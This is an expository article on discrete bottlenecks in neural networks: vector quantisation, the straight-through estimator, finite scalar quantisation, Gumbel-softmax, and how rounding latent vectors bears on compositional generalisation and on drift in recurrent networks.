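# Vector quantisation and compositional generalisation in neural networks

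## Discrete bottlenecks and the tests of compositional generalisation

A discrete bottleneck is a point in a neural network through which only a finite set of values can pass. Elsewhere the network uses numbers that can vary by any small amount, but at the bottleneck it replaces them with an entry from a fixed list. Some researchers hope that such networks will cope better with new combinations of familiar things, and with problems longer than those they were trained on. The argument for this is old, but experiments have given mixed results.

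A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The formula runs in stages, called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. A list that represents all or part of an input inside the network is called a latent vector. For example, a picture of a blue circle might enter as thousands of pixel values and become, a few layers later, a latent vector of ten numbers, none of which need be meaningful to a person.

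In many networks, an encoder compresses the input into a short latent vector, and a decoder must produce the output from that vector alone. The narrow point between them is called the bottleneck, and the decoder cannot recover any information the encoder discards there. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, trained two kinds of these networks to reconstruct images. One had a continuous bottleneck of ten numbers, and the other had a discrete bottleneck that passed a message of at most ten symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Each value that a discrete bottleneck permits is called a code, and the full set of codes is the codebook. In vector quantisation, the codebook is a learned table of vectors, and the network replaces each latent vector with the nearest one in the table.

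### Two ways to test

Compositional generalisation means behaving correctly on new combinations of parts from the training data, or on longer chains of familiar steps. A network can have either ability without the other. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which proposed five behavioural tests for neural networks, calls the first systematicity and the second productivity.

One test of compositional generalisation uses held-out combinations. For example, a network trains on red circles and blue squares and is then tested on a blue circle. It has already seen both blue and circles, so a failure comes from the new pairing. The blue circle is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This matters outside the laboratory because the number of combinations multiplies with each attribute that varies. One of the datasets that Xu and colleagues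 used shows an object held by a robot arm, and varies six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three backgrounds and forty positions along each of two axes. These combine to give 1,036,800 different pictures, even though each shows a single object against a plain background.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, arranged such combinations in a grid, with the values of one attribute along each side. In their basic setting, each attribute has three values and the network trains on two combinations for each value, which leaves three of the nine cells for testing. A standard image classifier scored near 100% on new pictures from the six training cells. On the other three, its accuracy fell by 27 to 95%, depending on the dataset and attribute, although it barely fell for a few attributes. These figures are generous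 because the experimenters chose the best version of each network by its score on the test cells. In a sparser grid, training on four times as many pictures from the same cells still left an accuracy gap of 60 to 80%. Training on more cells did help, and once they covered over three quarters of the grid, accuracy on the rest passed 90% for most datasets.

A combination can also look new when it is equivalent to one seen in training. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), one network has to convey to another a rule for transforming a picture, and each rule is a chain of simple operations. Recolouring a picture and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating it and then recolouring it, so a held-out chain may compute the same transformation as a chain the network has already practised. The experimenters checked for such duplicates and found that only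 6 of the 212 held-out pairs were new transformations, compared with 100 of the 300 held-out triples, so they tested generalisation on triples.

The other test keeps the same parts but requires more steps. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, gave networks problems made up of variables, some with stated values and the rest defined from other variables by addition, subtraction and multiplication. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23 (6 × 14 is 84, which becomes 15). The networks were trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128, and a problem counted as solved only if every value was right. Networks that wrote out their working step by step were nearly perfect up to 32 variables and stayed accurate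 until about 40, after which their accuracy dropped quickly.

The drop can be sharper than that. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, studied networks that must work out a small invented grammar from a few examples and apply it to new inputs. No training input was longer than eight tokens (invented words). One network, a Transformer (the design behind most language models), answered 64.5% of eight-token inputs correctly and 16.3% of nine-token ones, even though the correct answers were no longer than those it had seen in training. The network hardly ever produced answers longer than eight tokens. When given the first eight tokens of a longer answer, it stopped there with a probability of at least 0.98. Some errors that look like a failure to learn a rule therefore occur because the network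 has learned to stop after eight tokens.

Success on longer sequences is a poor test of whether a network can recombine known parts. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) states that productivity does not by itself entail systematic compositionality. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that success on longer sequences is neither necessary for systematic generalisation nor enough to show it. Their networks had to find a series of moves that turns one six-by-six board of digits into another. The largest network solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set but only 55.3% of boards on which the moves overlapped and partly undid one another, and the gap remained on problems no longer than those in training. When the researchers rearranged the moves to act on separate parts of the board, the score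 rose to 78.4%. Parts that interfere are therefore harder to combine than parts that do not, such as a colour and a shape, and most of the hopes for discrete codes concern the easier case.

### The argument from symbols

The classical reason to expect discreteness to help comes from philosophy of mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked the newly fashionable programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They imagined someone learning English from an enormous phrase book. The learner can memorise each entry without the others, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". The obvious explanation is that both sentences consist of the same words in different positions, and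 each word contributes roughly the same meaning to both. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought works the same way and must therefore have reusable parts.

They also knew of an argument from length, that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences, which a finite stock of unstructured ones could not supply. They set it aside because an opponent could deny that human abilities are unbounded, whereas they thought nobody could plausibly deny the point about John and the girl.

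The attraction of symbols for a network is that each one is exactly the same wherever it appears. A decoder that has learned to use the code for blue beside the code for square will receive the identical code for blue beside circle, whereas a continuous latent vector for blue may differ slightly depending on the shape it accompanies. Rounding can also remove small errors before they build up over many steps. This is the idea behind anchoring, which returns latent vectors to a fixed set of codes between steps.

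But Fodor and Pylyshyn required more than symbols. They argued that a representation must have parts that carry meaning, and that processing must respond to those parts. They illustrate the first requirement with a toy network in which a node labelled "A&B" is linked to a node labelled "A". The network appears to infer A from A&B, but the node has no parts corresponding to those in its label, and the link would not help the network infer C from C&D. A code in a codebook has the same limitation. Entry 417 may stand for "large blue circle", but it has no part meaning "blue" that the decoder could use.

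A network may not need explicit symbols to get compositional structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the latent vectors of ordinary networks, including large language models, with sums of terms, one for each pairing of an item with its position, and the networks behaved much as before. They also edited single terms in the language model GPT-OSS, for instance to move "clever" from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model's behaviour changed as intended about 90% of the time. On this evidence, continuous networks already approximate symbol structures, and a discrete bottleneck could at most make those structures exact.

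One of their results suggests that exactness might be useful. A separate network, trained to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's latent vectors, got 71% right from the real vectors and 96% from the idealised sums. The comparison favours the idealised vectors, though, because the method builds them from the correct words and positions, which a network rounding its own noisy vector would not be given.

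### A thousand codes or thirty

Suppose that objects vary in size, colour and shape, with ten values of each. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, so a single codebook needs 1,000 codes to distinguish them all. If the training set leaves out one combination, such as the large blue circle, no training example pulls a code towards it. When the model later encounters a large blue circle, the latent vector may be nearest to the code for a similar object seen in training, such as the large blue square, and the decoder then draws a square. Or it may be nearest to a spare code, which the decoder has never been trained to interpret. The codebook stores whole combinations rather than separate sizes, colours and shapes, and rounding latent vectors to the nearest code does not change that.

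McCoy and colleagues make a similar point with a lookup table of word vectors. In such tables, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to the vector for "queen". If "queen" is left out of the training text, the sum no longer works, because training never adjusted that word's vector. The table has compositional structure only among words that appeared in training.

The alternative is to cut the latent vector into three segments, called heads, and give each its own codebook of ten codes. These 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 codes can still distinguish 1,000 inputs, since the network can combine any code from one head with any from the others. In general, S heads with K codes each give K<sup>S</sup> combinations from only S × K codes. *Product-Quantised Image Representation for High-Quality Image Synthesis* (2025) describes this arrangement for images and stresses that the network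 need not store or learn the combinations individually. If each head encodes one attribute, the result is a factored code, and the large blue circle needs no training examples of its own, because training has already shaped the codes for "large", "blue" and "circle" on other inputs.

Ten training objects are enough to use all thirty codes once, if the first size is paired with the first colour and the first shape, the second with the second, and so on. But the network could not learn to tell colour from shape, because each colour would always appear with the same shape. Uselis and colleagues proved a result for two attributes. If a network's latent vector is a sum of one part for each attribute, and the parts are sufficiently independent of each other, a simple classifier needs only two combinations per value to classify all the others correctly. With ten values per attribute, that is 20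 of the 100 possible combinations. The proof concerns continuous vectors and assumes the separation that a factored code is supposed to provide, so it shows the benefit of separation but not how to achieve it.

Using separate codebooks does not guarantee that each will encode a single attribute, such as colour or shape. The image model in *dNaViT* (2026) uses several codebooks to let more information through, and none has a predefined role. The language model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) likewise splits its vectors to get more combinations out of small codebooks. Training could easily lead each codebook to encode some colour and some shape. Each would then need a code for every mixture of the two, and the model would again have no code for the blue circle.

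Even if the bottleneck separates the parts of an image perfectly, later layers can mix them again. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder, without an encoder, to draw a blurred spot from its horizontal and vertical positions, which were given as separate inputs. Training covered every horizontal and every vertical position but left out a block of combinations in the middle of the picture. When given a position inside that block, the decoder typically drew several spots, overlaying remembered pictures that shared one coordinate or the other. It still failed when each horizontal and each vertical position had its own input unit, which is about as discrete as an input can be. The experimenters traced the signal through the network and found that successive layers mixed the two coordinates together again.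 The decoder succeeded when changes to its design or its training pictures forced it to draw each coordinate separately in the image. The blue circle therefore requires more than thirty well-trained codes, because the layers that read them must also treat the three parts separately.

### What to ask of an experiment

Results can depend on where the bottleneck sits and where generalisation is measured. The bottleneck may sit between an encoder and a decoder, between repeated steps of one computation, or in a separate component that prepares the data. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), replacing a discrete image tokeniser (the component that converts a picture into the pieces a generator works on) with a continuous one made no difference to recombination, as long as the generator's own training objective was continuous. The codes in a codebook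 are vectors, so a generator that receives them can still treat them as continuous. Xu and colleagues trained simple predictors to identify an object's attributes, and these often handled new combinations better when they used the layers just before or after the bottleneck than when they used the bottleneck itself.

It also matters whether the researchers or the network chose the codes. Altabaa and colleagues built a network that rounds its latent vectors between steps and almost perfectly solves problems four times larger than any in training. They specified the four parts of each code in advance (the type of token, the variable, the operation and the value), and during training they told the network which values it should have computed by each step. The result is good evidence that a network can generalise this way when given the right parts, but it does not show whether the network could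 find them unaided. Learning a codebook without assigned roles is harder because the network has to do this.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained a version with the same repeated steps and supervision but no rounding. It beat the networks that wrote out their working, and its accuracy declined slowly as the problems grew. Only the gap between this version and the rounded one can therefore count as evidence for discreteness, and the near-perfect scores also required training the network to correct deliberately planted errors. Other tests of discrete codes need a continuous control for the same reason. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, a sender limited to eight symbols from a vocabulary of thirty-two successfully communicated new triples of operations in 19.1% of attempts, but a channel carrying unrounded vectors managed 19.2%, so the result can't be credited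 to the symbols.

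## How a network rounds a vector to a code

A network that rounds vectors usually has to learn the permitted vectors, unlike the whole numbers used to round a single number, which are known in advance. It has to learn them while the encoder that produces the latent vectors is still changing. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which learns the permitted vectors and the encoder together. Many later discrete bottlenecks reuse parts of it.

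### Choosing the nearest code

The codebook contains K vectors, e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>K</sub>, each as long as the latent vector z that comes out of the encoder. The network measures the distance from z to every one of them and finds the nearest:

k = argmin<sub>j</sub> ‖z − e<sub>j</sub>‖

Here ‖z − e<sub>j</sub>‖ is the straight-line distance, and argmin picks the index j that makes it smallest. The decoder then receives e<sub>k</sub> instead of z. For a picture, the encoder produces a grid of latent vectors, and the network rounds each of them using the same codebook. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues turned pictures of 128 by 128 pixels into grids of 32 by 32 codes, each chosen from a codebook of 512.

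Training an ordinary variational autoencoder includes a penalty for latent vectors that stray from a prior, a distribution chosen in advance. The VQ-VAE's encoder picks one code with certainty, and its prior gives all K codes the same probability, so the penalty always equals log K and training can ignore it.

### Getting a gradient through the rounding

Training uses a loss, a number measuring how wrong the output is, and a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each adjustable number increases. Each training step moves the adjustable numbers slightly against the gradient. Rounding z to the nearest code prevents the encoder from learning this way. A slight change in z almost always leaves the nearest code the same, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. At the boundary between two codes, the output jumps and there is no gradient.

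The straight-through estimator gets round this by ignoring the rounding when it computes gradients. Training works out how the loss depends on the decoder's input, e<sub>k</sub>, and applies that gradient unchanged to z. *Learning Product Codebooks using Vector Quantized Autoencoders for Image Retrieval* (2018) writes the decoder's input in a form that does this automatically:

decoder input = z + sg(e<sub>k</sub> − z)

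The stop-gradient operation, sg, leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant in the gradient calculation. When the network runs, the two copies of z cancel and the decoder receives exactly e<sub>k</sub>, but only the first z contributes to the gradient.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed it for units that output either 0 or 1. They call it clearly biased, meaning that it is wrong on average. It has the right sign with one layer of such units, but not necessarily with more. It still did well in practice. In their test on handwritten digits, a network that used it to train 0-or-1 units, which chose the parts of the network to run, misclassified 1.39% of test pictures. The next best of the seven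 versions had no such units and misclassified 1.60%. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some researchers use the same name for a more careful estimator, derived for units that switch on at random. The VQ-VAE uses the crude version, which just copies the gradient.

### Three losses

The copied gradient trains the encoder but not the codebook, because e<sub>k</sub> appears only inside the stop-gradient. The VQ-VAE therefore adds two more terms to its loss:

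loss = reconstruction loss + ‖sg(z) − e<sub>k</sub>‖² + β‖z − sg(e<sub>k</sub>)‖²

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the decoder's output is from the original input. It trains the decoder directly and the encoder through the straight-through estimator. The second term, the codebook loss, uses the squared distance between the encoder's output z and the chosen code. It holds z fixed and pulls the code towards it. The third term, the commitment loss, uses the same squared distance but holds the code fixed and pulls z towards it.

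Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codes can adjust. Training can then diverge, with latent vectors growing without limit, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019). Van den Oord and colleagues set the commitment loss's weight, β, to 0.25 and found that results did not vary for values from 0.1 to 2.0, although they expected the best value to depend on the scale of the reconstruction loss.

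Suppose four codes lie at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder outputs z = (0.8, 0.4). The squared distances from z to the codes are 0.80, 0.20, 1.00 and 0.40 respectively, so the network picks the nearest code, (1, 0).

The codebook loss is 0.20. Its gradient for the chosen code is twice the difference between the code and the latent vector, or (0.4, −0.8). With a step size of 0.1, training moves the code from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.08), a fifth of the way to z. The other three codes do not move. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) traces codebook collapse to encoder outputs that drift away from codes that, like these three, are not updated.

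The commitment loss is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and its gradient for z is (−0.1, 0.2). Suppose the decoder would produce a better picture if its second input were larger, so that the gradient of the reconstruction loss at the decoder's input is (0, −1). The straight-through estimator copies this gradient to z, which makes the total gradient for z (−0.1, −0.8). Training cannot adjust z directly, so it adjusts the encoder's weights to move z in the opposite direction to this gradient. If z moved by exactly 0.1 times the gradient, it would arrive at (0.81, 0.48). The reconstruction loss also changes the decoder's weights, which the other two losses don't affect.

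The reconstruction loss pushes the second number of z up, while the commitment loss pulls it back towards the code. If the decoder's gradient stayed the same, z would reach about (0.82, 0.64) after three steps. The old code would have moved towards it, to about (0.91, 0.24), but (1, 1) would now be slightly nearer to z. The network would then switch codes, and the decoder's second input number would jump from 0.24 to 1. Training therefore changes which code the network selects through many small movements of z, the first of which leave the selection unchanged.

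A running average is a common replacement for the codebook loss. The best position for a code is the average of the latent vectors assigned to it. If (0.8, 0.4), (1.1, −0.1) and (0.8, 0) all round to the same code, that code belongs at (0.9, 0.1). Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, so the network updates a running average for each code instead of computing the average afresh. Van den Oord and colleagues describe this method in an appendix and recommend keeping 99% of the old value at each step. *Generative Models* (2026) still teaches it as an alternative to the codebook loss.

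The procedure reduced accuracy only slightly. On a standard set of small photographs, the VQ-VAE scored 4.67 bits per colour value, a measure of how well a model predicts the pictures, where lower is better. A similar network with continuous latent vectors scored 4.51, and an earlier method for training discrete latent vectors scored 5.14.

### Heads that share a codebook

As described earlier, a VQ-VAE with a single latent vector per object needs a separate code for every combination of attributes. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) cut the vector into heads of equal length, find the nearest code for each head in a shared codebook, and join the results in their original order. If a latent vector of eight numbers has four heads of two numbers each, the four codes at the corners of the square give 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 rounded vectors. The losses are those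 of the VQ-VAE, averaged over the heads, again with a weight of 0.25 on the commitment loss. The codebook starts from clusters found in the latent vectors.

Sharing a codebook assumes that every head can use the same set of vectors. A code can still mean different things in different heads. The vector (1, 0) might stand for "blue" in the first head and "square" in the second, and the decoder can tell them apart by position. But both heads then influence the same stored vector during training, and a value that suits the first may not suit the second.

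### Scalar codebooks and fixed grids

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) split the latent vector as finely as possible, making each head a single number. In latent quantisation, each dimension has its own short list of permitted values, and the network rounds each number to the nearest value on its list. Each list starts with ten values spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, which training then adjusts using the codebook loss. The permitted vectors form a grid, though not necessarily an evenly spaced one.

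Single numbers stray from their codes less than long vectors do, so Hsu and colleagues could multiply the codebook and commitment losses by just 0.01 each, compared with 1 and 0.25 in the VQ-VAE. The smaller multipliers leave the network freer to rearrange its codes during training. They also applied unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights at every step and so favours simple mappings.

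Finite scalar quantisation also uses a grid but does not learn it. The method, introduced in *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023), squashes each number in the latent vector into a fixed range and rounds it to the nearest integer. For five levels, from −2 to 2, the squashing function is 2 tanh(z), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. The latent vector (0.8, 0.4) becomes (1.33, 0.76), which rounds to (1, 1). The network still needs the straight-through estimator, but it needs no codebook loss, because the codes are fixed, and no commitment loss, because the squashed numbers stay within a fixed range. Dimensions can have different numbers of levels. Four dimensions with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 codes, which Mentzer and colleagues used to replace a codebook of 1,024. The fixed grid has no learned numbers, whereas a typical learned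 codebook of 4,096 codes, each 512 numbers long, has about two million.

These schemes differ in how much the codes share values. Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with 25 codes in two dimensions. Storing each code as its own vector takes 25 × 2 = 50 numbers. Building the codes from five values per dimension takes ten, and using the same five values for both dimensions takes five.

| Scheme | Learned numbers for 25 codes | Codes that move when one learned number changes |
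|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each code | 50 | 1 |
| A list for each dimension | 10 | 5 |
| One list for both dimensions | 5 | 9 |
| A fixed grid | 0 | none |

The last column follows from the geometry. On a five-by-five grid, each value on the horizontal list sets the position of a column of five codes, so changing that value moves all five. When both dimensions share one list, each value sets both a column and a row. The column and row have one code in common, so changing the value moves nine codes.

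The same thing happens in the worked example. When each code had its own vector, one step of the codebook loss moved only (1, 0), to (0.96, 0.08). Suppose instead that each dimension has its own list containing 0 and 1. An equal step changes the 1 on the first list to 0.96 and the 0 on the second list to 0.08, which moves every code except (0, 1). With one shared list, all four would move. The number of codes that move together grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For a dataset with six attributes, Hsu and colleagues used twelve dimensions of ten values each. These 120 learned numbers define 10<sup>12</sup> codes, and changing any one number moves a tenth of them.

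With separate vectors, no training example would move the code for the missing large blue circle. On a grid, that code shares its coordinates with codes that do appear in training, so a change prompted by blue squares also moves the code for blue circles. Whether the change is right depends on whether the dimension being changed represents colour alone. If it represents a mixture of colour and shape, the grid carries that mixture over to the new object. Hsu and colleagues argue that reusing a few values in many combinations encourages the network to give each value one consistent meaning, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. They say they have no formal explanation of why the method works, though it separated attributes better than the earlier methods they tested.

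Tying the codes together more tightly is not always better. Hsu and colleagues also tried the single shared list and found it slightly worse, which they attributed to more stable training when each dimension adjusts its own values. A grid is also less flexible than separate vectors, which can gather where the latent vectors are densest, and it has codes in regions that no input reaches. *VP-VAE* (2026) objects that a fixed grid assumes the encoder can reshape its outputs to fill the grid evenly, with the dimensions independent of each other. Mentzer and colleagues think this is usually feasible because the encoder and decoder are flexible enough to absorb the distortion. On a standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better, their image generator scored 4.53 with a fixed grid and 4.51 with a learned codebook. These scores support their view for picture quality, but they did not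 test new combinations of attributes.

### Choosing by score

A network can also choose a symbol without measuring distances, by scoring every symbol on a list. It usually converts the scores to weights with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature beforehand controls how evenly the weight is spread. At a low temperature, the top-scoring symbol gets nearly all the weight.

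Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, used this to train networks that choose symbols at random. Suppose that the network gives symbol i the probability π<sub>i</sub>. If one adds a random number g<sub>i</sub>, drawn from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, to each log π<sub>i</sub> and picks the largest total, then each symbol wins with exactly its own probability. Picking the largest has no useful gradient, so Jang and colleagues replaced it with a softmax at temperature τ:

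y<sub>i</sub> = exp((log π<sub>i</sub> + g<sub>i</sub>)/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp((log π<sub>j</sub> + g<sub>j</sub>)/τ)

The decoder receives the list of shares y, and every symbol's score gets a gradient, whereas the VQ-VAE's codebook loss moves only the winning code. A low temperature makes the choice nearly discrete. If the totals for four symbols are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the top symbol's share is 0.64 at a temperature of 1, 0.86 at 0.5 and over 0.9999 at 0.1. A low temperature also makes the gradients very noisy, so training starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

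In the image experiments of Jang and colleagues, the temperature started at 1 and never fell below 0.5. The decoder is therefore trained on mixtures but has to work with single symbols in use. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same switch, training a network whose memory is a soft mixture of states and then using one state at a time in the finished controller. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) instead passes on a single symbol during training as well and uses the soft mixture only for the gradient. This removes the mismatch but brings back some of the bias of the straight-through estimator. On handwritten digits, Jang and colleagues got a test loss of 101.5 after training with soft mixtures and 107.8 after training with single symbols, although both versions used single symbols in the test.

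Another risk of soft mixtures is that the decoder learns to extract information from the shares, which are continuous numbers. Van den Oord and colleagues tried to train a network from scratch with a softened form of vector quantisation that hardens over time. They failed because the decoder always learned to undo the softening, so no rounding took place.

The simplest way to rule this out is to pick the top-scoring symbol, discard the scores, and feed the next stage that symbol's embedding, the learned vector stored for it. A network that gives 15 a probability of 60% and 14 a probability of 40% then passes on the same vector as one that gives 15 a probability of 100%. But if the top symbol is wrong and the runner-up is correct, the next stage receives no information about the runner-up. Picking one symbol also blocks the gradient, but this matters less when the experimenters know the correct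 symbol at every step, because they can train the scores directly with an ordinary classification loss. Altabaa and colleagues had this information for their arithmetic problems. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) also had it in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, because they fix the permitted states in advance and train on the transitions of a known algorithm. When the correct symbols are unknown, the network has to be trained with one of the approximate gradients.

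Simplicial embeddings use a softmax instead of a hard choice of code. In *Simplicial Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning and Downstream Classification*, Lavoie, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2022) convert the encoder's output into groups of numbers, apply a softmax with a temperature to each group, and join the results. For objects with ten sizes, ten colours and ten shapes, three groups of ten numbers would be enough. Within a group, one number can rise only if others fall, which pushes each group towards having one dominant number. The method uses no random noise or rounding, so the gradient is exact, although it vanishes if the temperature is too low.

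Simplicial embeddings are only approximately discrete. Even at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01, many groups in one trained network had two entries near 0.5 instead of one near 1. Small differences in the shares pass through to the next layer, so the embeddings cannot remove small errors as rounding does. Anyone using them assumes that a strong push towards discreteness is enough. The layer can also be wide. Lavoie and colleagues mostly used 5,000 groups of 13, or 65,000 numbers, and found that adding groups improved image classification.

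Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, using pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes with new combinations of colours and sizes. Adding the layer to an ordinary network improved its predictions only when the researchers also retrained the network over several generations, each starting with a fresh copy that learned to imitate the previous one. For the imitation stage, they drew a definite symbol from each group, so the successful version used hard discrete codes as training targets rather than as a bottleneck.

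## Rounding between repeated steps to stop drift

Some networks apply the same block of layers many times, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. A recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time, works this way. Such a network could in principle solve longer problems than those it was trained on by running for more steps, but its latent vector often drifts away from the values that the block learned to handle. Anchoring is meant to prevent this drift by rounding the latent vector to a code between steps.

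### Small errors and wrong codes

Suppose that after t steps the latent vector is a distance e<sub>t</sub> from its correct value. The next step multiplies this error by some factor L and adds a new error of at most ε, because training never makes the block exact:

e<sub>t+1</sub> ≤ L e<sub>t</sub> + ε

If ε is 0.01, the error can reach 0.5 after 50 steps when L is 1, and after 19 steps when L is 1.1. In both cases it would stay below 0.2 on ten-step problems, so training on short problems might never reveal the fault.

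If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L). But a block that shrinks every difference between latent vectors also shrinks the difference between "blue" and "red", and after enough steps the network can no longer distinguish the two. The block therefore needs to remove small differences while preserving large ones.

Rounding the latent vector to the nearest code after each step stops drift. If the codes are at least d apart, any vector less than d/2 from the correct code rounds to that code, and its error falls to zero. If a step that starts from a correct code always ends less than d/2 from the next correct code, and the first step starts from a correct code, then every later step does too. With codes 1 apart, an error of 0.01 per step never builds up, however many steps the network runs. The block's own state also never takes an unfamiliar value, provided that training has covered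 all the codes.

A larger error can round to the wrong code, and the code itself does not show that it is wrong. If this happens with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the network completes T steps without a mistake with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. When p is 0.1%, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Long computations therefore need either a tiny risk per step or a way to repair wrong codes. If later steps repaired 99% of wrong codes before they did any damage, the risk of a lasting error would fall to 0.001% per step, and about 99% of 1,000-step runs would succeed.

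A network can correct a wrong code only while it still has the information from which it computed the code. A network that has access to the whole problem at every step can compute the value again, but a recurrent network that reads each symbol once cannot, because it has lost that information.

### States that merged on long strings

Researchers saw this drift directly in the early 1990s, when they trained recurrent networks to imitate finite state machines. A finite state machine reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For example, a machine that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains "000" needs four states. Three correspond to the string so far ending in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, and the fourth corresponds to "000" having already appeared.

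In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained networks with four or five internal units on this and similar tasks. Each training set had 100 to 300 strings of at most 20 symbols. The only feedback was whether each complete string was legal, so the networks had to find suitable states themselves. Zeng and colleagues plotted the units' outputs and found that they formed separate clusters. The network jumped from cluster to cluster as it read each symbol, much like a state machine. But on much longer strings, the clusters merged and eventually became indistinguishable in 14 of the 15 trained networks. In one example, a network trained on strings of up to 15 symbols lost its clusters on strings of up to 50.

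Adding rounding to a network after training made it worse. In one case, accuracy on the training strings fell from 100% to 85%, because thresholds chosen in advance did not match where the clusters had formed. So Zeng and colleagues also rounded during training, setting each unit's output to either 0.2 or 0.8 before passing it to the next step. Four such units can hold 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 states, which was more than enough for machines with two to seven states. To get a gradient through the rounding, they used the slope of the smooth curve the unit would have followed without it. This method is closely related to the straight-through estimator and came nearly two decades before Hinton's lecture. Their journal article of the same year, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, 1993), suggests using the rule to train other networks with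 hard thresholds.

The rounded networks took about 30% more passes through the training data, perhaps partly because Zeng and colleagues applied a stricter standard and required zero errors. After training, their states stayed fixed on strings of any length. The network trained on the "000" task used six states, and merging the redundant ones gave exactly the four-state machine described above.

Stable states do not guarantee correct answers, since a network can settle on the wrong machine and follow it perfectly forever. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, also from 1993, thought that rigid rounding made the right machine harder to find, because the training error then stays flat over small changes to the weights and jumps at others. Their alternative, DOLCE, treats each latent vector h as a true state c<sub>i</sub> plus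 random noise. If the noise has the same spread σ around every state, the probability that h came from state i is proportional to

q<sub>i</sub> exp(−‖h − c<sub>i</sub>‖² / 2σ²)

where q<sub>i</sub> is how common the state is overall. When all the states are equally common, the most probable one is simply the nearest, as in vector quantisation. During training, DOLCE passes on an average of the states weighted by these probabilities, which allows an ordinary gradient. The assumed noise shrinks as the network's mistakes become smaller, so the average gradually hardens into a single state. A penalty also encourages the network to drop states it does not need.

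Das and Mozer compared five methods on seven simple languages of 0s and 1s, training on 50 to 150 strings of at most ten symbols and testing on 3,000 new ones. Two versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than networks with no rounding, with rounding added after training, or with rigid rounding throughout. The rigidly rounded networks' errors suggest that some of them had learned stable but incorrect machines. All the averages exclude runs that failed to fit the training strings, so they don't measure how often training succeeded.

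### Counting past the number of codes

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the idea to newer kinds of recurrent network. After each step, the network compares its latent vector with a set of learned codes, converts the similarities to weights with a softmax, and passes on the weighted average of the codes. They proved that as the softmax temperature approaches zero, a network with no other memory behaves exactly like a finite state machine.

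Wang and Niepert's experiments used a temperature of 1, so the network could pass on mixtures of codes, but the trained networks still behaved very much like state machines. They tried only five of the seven languages that Das and Mozer used, the ones an ordinary network could fit perfectly within an hour of training, and recovered the correct machine from the trained network on all five. The networks had 50 codes available but used only as many as the smallest correct machine needs. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) extended the paper in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, where they added the option of choosing codes by Gumbel-softmax and named the 1993 self-clustering networks as the most similar earlier work.

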